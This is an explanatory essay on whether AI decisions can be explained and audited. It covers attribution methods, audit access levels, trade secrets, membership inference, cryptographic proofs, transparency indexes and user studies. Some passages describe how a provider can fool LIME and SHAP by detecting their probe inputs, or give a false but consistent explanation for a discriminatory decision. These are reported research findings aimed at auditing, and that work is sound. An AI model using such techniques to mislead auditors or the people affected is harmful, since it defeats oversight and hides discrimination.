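Since a theorem about the worst case might not matter in practice, they also tested the methods on five tabular and three image datasets, all standard, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output depended on the input at all. Simpler methods that examine only how the model behaves near the given input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

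The same paper supports the case for queries in another way. Someone who wants to know whether the output depends on a feature can simply try different values. If the output would change by at least ε somewhere within a range δ, and can never change faster than L times the input, then n random queries will detect the dependence with probability of at least

1 - (1 - 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With an output change of 0.01, a range of 0.05 and L = 1, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries are needed. Black-box access can therefore be enough to answer a precise question, but the number of queries required rises steeply with the number of features. A ready-made ranking of features takes fewer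 queries but may not answer the question at all.

Rankings have a further problem when features are correlated. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together. A developer who trains a model twice may get one version that relies on income and another, equally accurate, that relies on savings. A ranking that stays the same for both versions must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, concludes that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once under these conditions. A computer check confirmed the proof's logic, but not that any given lender's models meet the conditions. The result doesn't rule out a faithful ranking of one fixed model, but to apply such a ranking, an auditor needs a record of which version made the decision.

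### When the provider is dishonest

So far the provider has answered every query truthfully. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how a provider can deceive both methods. LIME and SHAP send the model artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real people. A provider can build software that recognises such inputs and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real applicants. LIME and SHAP then describe the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but a provider might still find another way to deceive.

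The applicant is worse off still, because they do not run LIME and only receive an explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a person to somebody turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who excludes people for the colour of their skin will claim that their shoes were the reason.

They prove that one explanation can never expose the lie. Suppose the landlord's software secretly rejects A for being foreign. It can then proceed as follows:

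1. Reach the real decision with the discriminatory model.
2. Construct a second model that uses only permitted facts and gives the same decision for A.
3. Explain the second model's decision to A.

A can confirm that the explanation fits the decision and the file, since A has only two years of rental history, but cannot check whether the stated reason would lead to the same decision for other people. The second model is easy to find, because exactly half of all possible models that use only permitted facts agree with any given yes-or-no decision.

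Other people's results can expose the deception. If the software rejects one applicant and accepts another who is identical in every permitted respect, the permitted facts cannot explain the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that a discriminatory model always produces at least one. To see how hard such pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on data about 1,000 customers of a German bank, took the features that a bank might want to hide, and swapped them between customers. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status together changed the prediction in 4.25 per cent of cases, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27 per cent.

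At those rates, a tester who wants a 99 per cent chance of finding an incoherent pair must try about 107 pairs when exchanging all four features, and about 1,700 when exchanging only sex and marital status. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9 per cent chance.) A consumer organisation could do this, but an individual applicant could not. The landlord can also limit the number of queries or block anyone who sends too many. This example has few features, whereas Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that found up to 893 for advertising on Facebook.

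If the tester finds no pair, the model may still discriminate in cases the tester did not try. A pair proves that something other than the permitted facts made the difference, but this may not be discrimination. The cause may be a changed threshold, as with applicants A and C, or ordinary variation in a language model's answers. To rule out these other causes, the tester needs a record of the version and settings behind each decision, or a way to hold them fixed.

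The claim that explanation requires disclosure is hardest to reject when a person wants to check an explanation. Someone with only one decision and one explanation cannot do this without learning more, whether from further queries, other people's cases or the system itself. With the landlord's formula, seeing the weights would settle the matter, because a term for foreign applicants would be visible. The person would still have to know that these weights produced the decision, which takes either trust or a technical guarantee such as a cryptographic proof. They also could not tell from the weights that A's filing belongs to a stranger.

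## Who must see the information, and whether it can stay secret

An applicant who wants to check the landlord's explanation needs more information than the rejection letter contains, but someone else could examine it on the applicant's behalf. This may be better in Applicant A's case, because the court record that clears A contains a stranger's date of birth and address. A clerk at the screening company could check the record without showing it to A.

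Anyone who asks whether the landlord should disclose "the data" has to say which data, to whom, and for what purpose. An auditor could use the model's weights to look for discrimination, while a rival could use them to copy the model. An applicant who only wants to correct a mistake has little use for the weights.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access that a developer can give an auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the activity of some units or the probabilities from which a language model picks its next token. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and internal states, and lets the auditor train it further. "Outside-the-box" access provides information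 about how the developer built and uses the system, such as source code, training data, settings, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

An auditor can have outside-the-box access without any of the other kinds. An auditor who has read every document still can't test the model without being able to query it, and one who has the weights may know nothing about the training data. For the landlord's software, each kind of access would help answer different parts of NIST's three questions.

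| Access | What happened? | How? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What the software decides today for a given input | Which changes to the input change the decision | Whether the stated reason fits the cases tried |
| Grey-box | How close a decision is to the threshold, if the software shows probabilities | Some of the intermediate steps | Little more than with black-box access |
| White-box | Whether the weights reproduce a logged output from the logged inputs | The whole calculation, though in a large network nobody may be able to interpret it | Which facts lower the score, but not whether they should |
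| Outside-the-box | Where the filing came from and which threshold applied in March, if the landlord kept records | How training arrived at -1.2 for a filing | What the landlord wanted and which alternatives the developer rejected |

Black-box tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for pandering across many conversations. With white-box access, the auditor could also check whether the model's internal states differ between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If classifiers could not use those states to tell the two groups apart, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not treat them differently, though not proof, since a classifier might miss information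 that the model represents in another form.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. It also notes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. This is a large part of why auditors want more access and developers hesitate to give it.

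### Trade secrets, gaming and copying

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it. xAI relies on this argument in its challenge to California's disclosure law, and *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) accepts that protecting trade secrets can be a legitimate reason not to publish how a lender makes decisions. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding the information from an auditor who isn't allowed to share it.

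Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards for such audits. An auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses and must avoid conflicts of interest. A developer could also let auditors analyse a model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Such an interface is hard to design because some results that look harmless, such as the weights multiplied by their inputs, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. But Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

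People can also exploit a rule once they know it. Kroll and colleagues mention tax audits and extra screening at airports, where published criteria would help tax cheats and terrorists avoid attention. If the landlord published the formula, an applicant with an income 2.5 times the rent, no eviction filing and six months of rental history could work out that ten months would be enough to pass, and might then claim ten. This works only if nobody checks the facts applicants supply, so the landlord could prevent it by asking for the old lease. Random selection helps where checking everybody is impossible. If a tax office picks some returns at random, a cheat who knows all the other criteria still risks an audit.

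An explanation can also help someone copy the model. Suppose the software tells A the probability of 0.45 and explains it with a gradient, which lists how fast the probability would rise with each input: 0.124 for rental history, 0.099 for the income ratio and -0.297 for the filing. In logistic regression, each of these numbers is the weight multiplied by p(1 - p), where p is the probability. The weight on rental history is therefore

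0.124 / (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.5

The same division gives 0.4 for income and -1.2 for the filing, and A's score then gives the constant. A rival could copy the whole model from one explained decision. Without the explanation, the rival would need the model's probabilities for four well-chosen made-up applicants, because the formula has four unknown numbers.

A neural network has far more unknowns, but *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) cites research that reconstructed models from gradients and from counterfactual explanations. The paper adds that copying a model's behaviour is unavoidable as long as people can query it. Withholding explanations can therefore make copying slower and more expensive, but cannot prevent it.

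### How explanations leak training data

Shokri and colleagues' own experiments are about the people in the training data. In a *membership inference attack*, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If the training data consists of hospital patients' records, a positive answer reveals that the person was in hospital.

The attack works because training tends to move the model's decision boundary (the line where its answer changes) away from the training examples. Small changes to one of those examples then hardly affect the output, so the numbers in its gradient explanation are small. The attacker subtracts the average of these numbers from each one, squares the results and adds them up. If the total is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. In an invented example with three inputs, the explanation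 (0.01, -0.02, 0.01) gives a total of 0.0006, while (0.12, 0.10, -0.30) gives 0.11. With a threshold between these totals, the attacker would guess that only the first record was in the training data.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks. Half of the records they gave the attacker came from the training data, so random guesses would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Did the attack beat guessing? |
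|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shoppers) | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 93% | 53% | No |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 97% | 29% | No |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census) | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack tends to work when a model does much better on its training data than on new data, because such a model has partly memorised the training data. The image models are an exception, because the size of their gradients varies so much between images that membership is hard to detect. The landlord's formula has only four weights for thousands of records, so it would probably leak as little as the census model.

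An explanation also may not add to what an attacker can already learn. When Shokri and colleagues combined an explanation with the model's full prediction, the attack worked only as well as it did with the more informative of the two alone. The added risk is therefore clearest when the software would otherwise reveal only its decision.

The attack did no better than guessing against explanations from LIME, though Shokri and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale. They suspect that LIME leaks less because it queries the model with artificial inputs unlike the training data. They regard this as a flaw in the method, because an explanation of a memorised example should reflect that the model memorised it. The artificial inputs also allow a dishonest provider to deceive LIME.

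Later research has extended these attacks to other models and forms of explanation. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) applies them to fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports that Integrated Gradients generally leaks less than raw gradients, but that a simple model built to explain a complex one as a whole can leak more than the complex model does. One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes a version for explanations that aims to keep them accurate.

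The most serious leak comes from explaining an output by showing the training examples that influenced it most, because those examples are other people's records. Using Koh and Liang's influence functions, Shokri and colleagues found that, for datasets with many features, an attacker who chose the queries well could reconstruct almost the entire training set. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities were at greater risk of exposure. An auditor could examine the past tenants' files that most influenced the landlord's -1.2, but the landlord could not reasonably send those files to every rejected applicant.

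### Why publishing the source code is not the answer

Legal scholars had been calling for more transparency in automated decisions for twenty years. Kroll and colleagues responded that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair.

Disclosing source code is often insufficient because most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from it. In machine learning, the source code also doesn't include the trained model. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. People can still verify particular programs, especially if the designers made them easy to check.

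Publishing a rule also doesn't prove that anyone followed it. A traveller picked out for a search may wonder whether the published procedure selected him or an official with a grudge did. This is harder to settle when the rule is to search travellers at random, say one in a hundred, because any particular search is consistent with the rule and an official could rerun the program until it picked the traveller he wanted.

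Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Kroll and colleagues provide some support for it with regard to source code, but they also criticize relying on such tests, which reveal little about untried inputs or why two outputs differ. Weights, training data and records of decisions can provide information that neither source code nor these tests can.

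Kroll and colleagues think that publication is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove that it followed its rule without revealing it. They call their goal *procedural regularity* and break it down into four guarantees:

1. The organisation used the same rule for every decision.
2. It fixed the rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew whom the rule would affect.
3. Each decision can be reproduced from the rule and the inputs.
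4. No interested party controlled any random choices.

According to the description of Microsoft's talk *Accountable Algorithms*, organisations often do not need to publish their source code or the underlying data, because they can provide evidence in other ways.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A cryptographic *commitment* can provide the second guarantee. It works like a sealed envelope that the landlord hands over before the first application arrives:

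1. The landlord writes down the four weights and the threshold of 0.60, and adds a long random number.
2. The landlord computes a cryptographic hash of this text and publishes that short code with the date.
3. If a court later wants to check a decision, the landlord gives the text to the court's expert, who computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

The commitment is *binding* because the landlord cannot feasibly find a different rule with the same hash. It is also *hiding*, meaning the published hash reveals nothing about the rule. Without the random number, a rival could try likely weights until one set produced the right hash. If the landlord had used commitments from the start, raising the threshold after March would have required a new commitment. Applicant A could then have seen that the rule had changed since the landlord accepted C, without learning either rule.

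### Proving a calculation without revealing it

The court's expert still has to see the rule in the third step. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the landlord prove a statement about a secret without showing the secret to anyone.

A small version of a protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how this is possible. It uses arithmetic in which only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The landlord's secret is 7. The landlord has published 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, and wants to prove that they know the secret behind it.

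1. The landlord picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The applicant replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The landlord computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends 3, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps on this clock and 25 leaves 3 after division by 11.
4. The applicant checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ on the clock. Both leave 8.

The check succeeds because both sides equal 2 raised to the power 4 + 3 × 7. The answer in step 3 does not reveal the 7, because the landlord's random number could have made that answer any number from 0 to 10. Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but will fail on the other ten. With numbers this small, the applicant could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use very large numbers.

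Newer systems can prove the result of a whole calculation by first translating it into a long series of additions and multiplications. The landlord could then prove the statement "I know weights that match my published commitment, and for the inputs 2, 2.5 and 1 they give a probability below 0.60." A would learn that the committed rule led to the rejection, but would not learn the weights.

### Proving an explanation with ExpProof

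The landlord might apply the committed rule and still lie about the reason. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a bank that explains its decisions with LIME. The bank commits to the model's weights in advance. Each customer then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that the bank produced the explanation by running LIME correctly on the committed model. The bank therefore can't use one model for the decision and a harmless one for the explanation.

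A dishonest bank could also choose the altered copies of the customer's file that LIME relies on. Yadav and colleagues prevent this by combining a random number the bank has committed to with one from the customer. Neither side then controls the choice, which satisfies Kroll and colleagues' fourth guarantee.

Proving every step of LIME would be slow, particularly the search for the simple model with the smallest error. The system checks the result of the search instead of repeating it. Along with the simple model, the bank supplies evidence that no model of this kind could have an error below a certain value. If the model's error is 0.31 and the lower limit is 0.30, the customer knows that the error is at most 0.01 above the smallest possible.

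Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, one on income and two on credit, with between 14 and 23 input features. The models were small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests combined the votes of five or six decision trees. For neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant that looks for explanations near the decision boundary took almost 5 minutes per proof. Yadav and colleagues had to round the neural networks' weights to make the networks work with the proof software, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

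A minute and a half is acceptable for a loan decision, but proofs for language models take much more computation. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT, an earlier system, took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token reply on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model generated the reply in 0.095 seconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. The proof shows only that the specified model wrote the reply and does not explain why the model wrote it.

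In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a language model's weights and proves that they achieve a stated score on a public set of texts. An auditor can then trust the score without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation, but learns nothing about how the model achieved it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose Applicant A receives a valid proof that the committed model and a correct run of LIME produced the explanation "because of the eviction filing". The filing still belongs to a stranger, so the input should have been 0 instead of 1. The proof can't reveal this error because it covers only the calculation that starts from that input.

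Yadav and colleagues warn that a developer can also, before committing to a model, train it to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations, and their system would still prove that those explanations were computed correctly. LIME's limitations remain too, since the proof shows only that the bank ran the method correctly.

Proofs of training address some of these gaps. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that the stated training procedure produces that model from that dataset, without revealing anything about either. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove which dataset a language model was trained on while keeping the dataset secret. These proofs would expose a developer who claimed to have used one dataset but had used another.

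Proofs of training don't show that the data are any good. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes certificates of how well a model will perform on new cases, but excludes attacks in which the provider forges the dataset or chooses it freely. If the screening company attached court cases to the wrong tenants throughout the 5,000 records, a proof of training would confirm that the landlord's model came from exactly those faulty records. Keeping the records secret would prevent outsiders from noticing the mistake. A court could digitally sign its records, which would prove that the filings were real but not that the company had matched them to the right people.

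Replying to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) makes the broader objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory results. For example, if landlords take tenants from one group to court more readily than others, a rule that penalises tenants for these filings will disadvantage that group even if landlords apply it identically to everyone. Detecting this requires comparing results across groups. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good, and they propose other tools to check for discrimination, so the disagreement is mainly about how much such tools can do.

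### What AI companies publish

Few of these techniques are in use for commercial language models, so the public mostly depends on what developers publish voluntarily or because the law requires it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

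The index divides its criteria into three domains. Upstream criteria are about what goes into a model, model criteria are about the model itself, and downstream criteria are about its distribution and use.

| Domain | Examples | Findings for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Training data, human labour, computing power | The most opaque domain, with the largest differences between companies |
| Model | Capabilities, risks, access for outside testers | Many test results, but often too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them |
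| Downstream | Usage policies, usage data, social impact | Little about how people use the models or how this affects the economy |

Having business customers seems to make AI companies more open. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses received, on average, around five times as many upstream points as the other nine. IBM's score suggests that an AI company can stay in business without keeping such information secret, though a company that sells directly to consumers may have less to gain from openness.

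The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change, because Wan and colleagues revised the criteria and added companies. But many companies assessed in 2024 also scored lower, including OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Some companies stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024, but not in 2025. The index covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

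To meet one of the criteria, a company must disclose the five main sources of each type of training data. Like the summaries that the EU and California require, this list would not explain a particular output. The index also measures only public information, so a company with a low score may disclose much more to a regulator.

### Regulators and embedded evaluators

Under the EU's AI Act, different recipients get different information about general-purpose models. The public gets a summary of the training content. Companies that build products on a model get documentation of its capabilities and limits. The European Commission can request more detailed technical documentation, including on the model's design and the origin of its data.

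Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or to investigate serious risks, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, which would usually be more useful than source code for explaining what a language model does. Providers that refuse can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so officials may learn the cause of a failure without being able to publish all the evidence.

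AI companies have also voluntarily promised to admit outsiders. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The companies can reinterpret or withdraw these promises, unlike a provider's duties under the AI Act.

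How much such evaluators can explain will depend on the terms of their access. METR's investigators at OpenAI, for example, had agreed not to examine how the agents' training might have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators with similar terms would face the same limit, however long they stayed. People outside the company would need to know about such limits to interpret the findings, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to state their access and methods.

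## Why disclosed information may still not explain

An evaluator who works inside an AI company is usually an expert with weeks to spend on the material, but most people who receive information about a machine learning system have neither the expertise nor the time. If the landlord sent Applicant A the four weights, the threshold of 0.60 and the log of the decision, A would have everything needed to recompute the probability of 0.45. But A might not know how, or might do the sum correctly and still not see which fact to dispute. A person can also understand a reason and be unable to act on it, for instance if nobody at the landlord's office answers complaints.

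### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reached a result. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret. The people affected may lack the expertise to read code or models. Or the model may be too large and strange for anyone to follow, because a learning algorithm adjusts weights to fit the data, whether or not a person can understand the result.

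| Source of opacity | The landlord's formula | A language model with billions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Publishing the weights and threshold ends it | Publishing the weights ends it for the weights, but not for the training data |
| Lack of expertise | A needs help with one formula from school mathematics | A needs a specialist |
| Scale of the model | Not a problem with four weights | Remains even for the developers |

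Disclosure removes only secrecy. It can help with lack of expertise if the information goes to an expert, such as an auditor, or if an expert rewrites it for A. It does not help with scale. Researchers had to reverse-engineer even their own small network to learn how it added.

These obstacles are hard to tell apart without seeing the model. A company that wants to protect a simple formula can claim that its model is too complex to explain, and a customer who hasn't seen the model can't contradict it.

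### Seeing a system and knowing how it works

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a broader case against relying on disclosure in *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms accountable. They observe that people often assume that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limitations of this ideal of transparency, several of which affect explanation.

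An organisation can hide an important fact by publishing it among thousands of unimportant ones. If the landlord replied to A with every server log of the past year, the eviction filing would be somewhere among them. Disclosure also assumes that readers are competent and interested, and have some power over the organisation. The information can be out of date, too. A description of the landlord's software from March gives the wrong threshold for an application in June. Disclosure can also harm people, as it would if the landlord sent A the stranger's date of birth and address.

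Ananny and Crawford argue that people should look across a whole system, including the people and organisations involved as well as the software, instead of only inside one part of it. A's case supports their argument, because the mistake lay with the screening company and not in the formula.

But looking across a system takes more disclosure than looking inside a formula, because A would need information from the landlord, the screening company and the court. *Seeing without knowing* is therefore a strong argument that publishing an algorithm is not enough for an organisation to have explained itself, but it does not show how A could manage without the information.

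### Pricing flats with a visible model

Experiments can test whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help.

All participants saw the same predictions and the same eight facts about each flat, including the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and it was either "clear", with its weights shown, or a black box. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

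Participants in the first experiment practised on ten flats and learned their real prices. For each of twelve more flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were unusual one-bedroom flats, one with two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, with three. Neither model accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The two extra bathrooms in the invented flat added $700,000 to the prediction, as much as another 700 square feet would have.

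People who saw the clear two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary flats, however, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, although every group would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted its predictions. On the flat with three bathrooms, where the model's prediction was too high, people with a clear model corrected it less than people with a black box did.

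| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did a clear model make the large error harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices at a tenth of the New York level | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's predictions, and half the people saw a warning about odd flats | Yes without the warning, but no reliable difference with it |

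The flat with two bathrooms was real, so the researchers could compare the estimates with its sale price. In the first two experiments, people with a clear model made larger errors on this flat than people with a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

#### Why more information made people worse

The researchers suggest that numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They also suggest that people may have anchored on their own guess at the model's prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed its prediction accurately, so they started from a figure that was much too high. Those shown a black box often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started lower.

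The fourth experiment left out the guessing, and people still did worse with the clear model, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole cause. Warning people that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed most of the difference, which is consistent with distraction. But nobody measured where people were looking. The visible formula might instead have made the price seem justified, and a warning would probably counteract that too.

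The third experiment also tested how far people moved towards the model's advice, using a standard measure:

weight of advice = |final estimate - first estimate| / |model's prediction - first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway towards the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ reliably between the clear model, which used two facts about each flat, and the black box, which used eight. Committing to a price beforehand may have made people look at each flat properly, which would explain why the clear model did no harm in this experiment.

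Too much detail may itself be harmful. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated most from those predictions on ordinary flats and made the largest errors in estimating prices. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results they had planned to test.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on what the information lets people check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Someone pricing a flat gets no such easy check from a list of weights, because the list doesn't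 show whether the weights suit that flat.

#### What the black-box groups already knew

These experiments tested the effect of adding the weights when the inputs were already visible, so they do not show that people are better off with less disclosure in general. Everyone, including the people with a black box, saw the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which revealed the problem. For A, the entry about an eviction is one of the inputs, and if A could not see it, A would be worse off than anybody in the study.

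The participants with a black box were also setting a price, which is a different task from explaining the model. They could tell that $700,000 was too much to add for two bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat, but could not know that the model had added that amount. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew because they could see the weights. Although the weights distracted the participants who saw them, the researchers used them to predict and explain the error, and to design flats on which the model would fail. They write that designing these flats would have been more difficult with a black box.

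The participants were members of the public using one simple model for one task. Professional valuers might make better use of the weights, since they would already be suspicious of a small flat with three bathrooms.

### When seeing the workings lowers confidence

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a different effect, on what people believe about a system. They built a web page called the E-meter, where people wrote about an emotional experience while a gauge rated their text from negative to positive. The gauge used a linear model with a weight for each of 600 words. The model was not very accurate, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

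Some people saw only the gauge. Others also saw each word coloured according to how positive or negative the model rated it, which disclosed nearly everything about how the system worked.

In a first study with 12 students, only half of those who saw the gauge alone formed a correct idea of how the system worked. One wondered whether the gauge was responding to tone or moving at random. The coloured words cleared this up for some students. One, who had written about a best friend's arrest, realised from the colours that the system had rated "best friend" as positive. Another had a theory of the system that fitted the gauge well, but lost confidence in it on seeing the colours.

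The second study had 41 participants and measured the gap between how people rated their own text and how the gauge rated it. In the equation that Springer and Whittaker fitted to the results, showing the coloured words changed a person's rating of the system's accuracy by about

-1.4 + 1.06 × gap

When there was no gap between the gauge and the writer, seeing the workings lowered the rating by 1.4 points. When the gap was 2, seeing them raised the rating by about 0.7 points. The effect changes direction at a gap of about 1.3.

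People who had been satisfied with the gauge discovered that it got individual words wrong. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the system count "thrilled" as very positive. People who had been dissatisfied could see that the system was doing something sensible, and some gave it credit for that.

The E-meter did ignore context, so people who trusted it less after seeing this had learned something true, though Springer and Whittaker present their fall in confidence as a drawback of transparency. For them the disclosure worked as an explanation, even though they liked the system less. The rise in confidence among the others is more worrying, because they themselves judged that the gauge was still wrong about their text. The study had only 41 participants, who had nothing at stake, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

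The second study also supports the view that some disclosure is necessary. Two people who had only the gauge thought the system was measuring how fast they typed. They could have tested this by typing the same text slowly, but apparently didn't think of it. The coloured words would have ruled out that explanation immediately.

### Gist and verbatim detail

Broniatowski uses fuzzy-trace theory, from psychology, to explain why exact information often fails to help. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of the same information at once. One is verbatim and contains the exact details. Another is the gist, a simple and imprecise summary of what the information means to that person. People generally base decisions on the gist.

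Suppose a weather model gives a 6.1342 per cent chance of rain and somebody is deciding whether to go to the beach. The four decimal places make no difference. The person concludes that there is essentially no chance of rain, and goes. A's rejection also has a gist at more than one level of detail:

| Level | What A might take from the decision |
|---|---|
| A category | There is an eviction case in my file |
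| An order | The software rates me below the people it accepts |
| Verbatim detail | My probability was 0.45 and the threshold was 0.60 |

Only the top row shows A what to do next, although it contains no numbers. It is also the row A is most likely to miss if the landlord sends only a formula in which the filing appears as "-1.2 × 1".

The results with the flats fit this account, though the researchers weren't testing it. People who saw two weights got better at reproducing the model's numbers, a verbatim skill, but no better at noticing that a price made no sense.

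The gist a person forms depends on what they already know. In Broniatowski's weather example, a meteorologist who also understands data science might look at the model's weights, recognise the signs of an approaching cold front, and stay at home despite the low percentage. The meteorologist also decides by a gist, "rain is a real possibility", but draws it from details that would mean nothing to most people going to the beach. Personality and skills also affect how willing and able people are to find meaning in technical detail. Broniatowski concludes that designers should adapt what a system displays to different kinds of user. Designers still have reason to keep the details, since the meteorologist needed them.

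### When an explanation must be both clear and accurate

NIST published four principles for systems that have to explain themselves, with Broniatowski as one of the contributors. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them as follows:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
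- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the process behind it.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

These requirements are separate, so a system can satisfy the "explanation" principle with a reason that is false and that nobody understands. Explanation accuracy also differs from decision accuracy. The landlord's software accurately explained that it rejected A "because of the eviction filing", but the decision was still a mistake.

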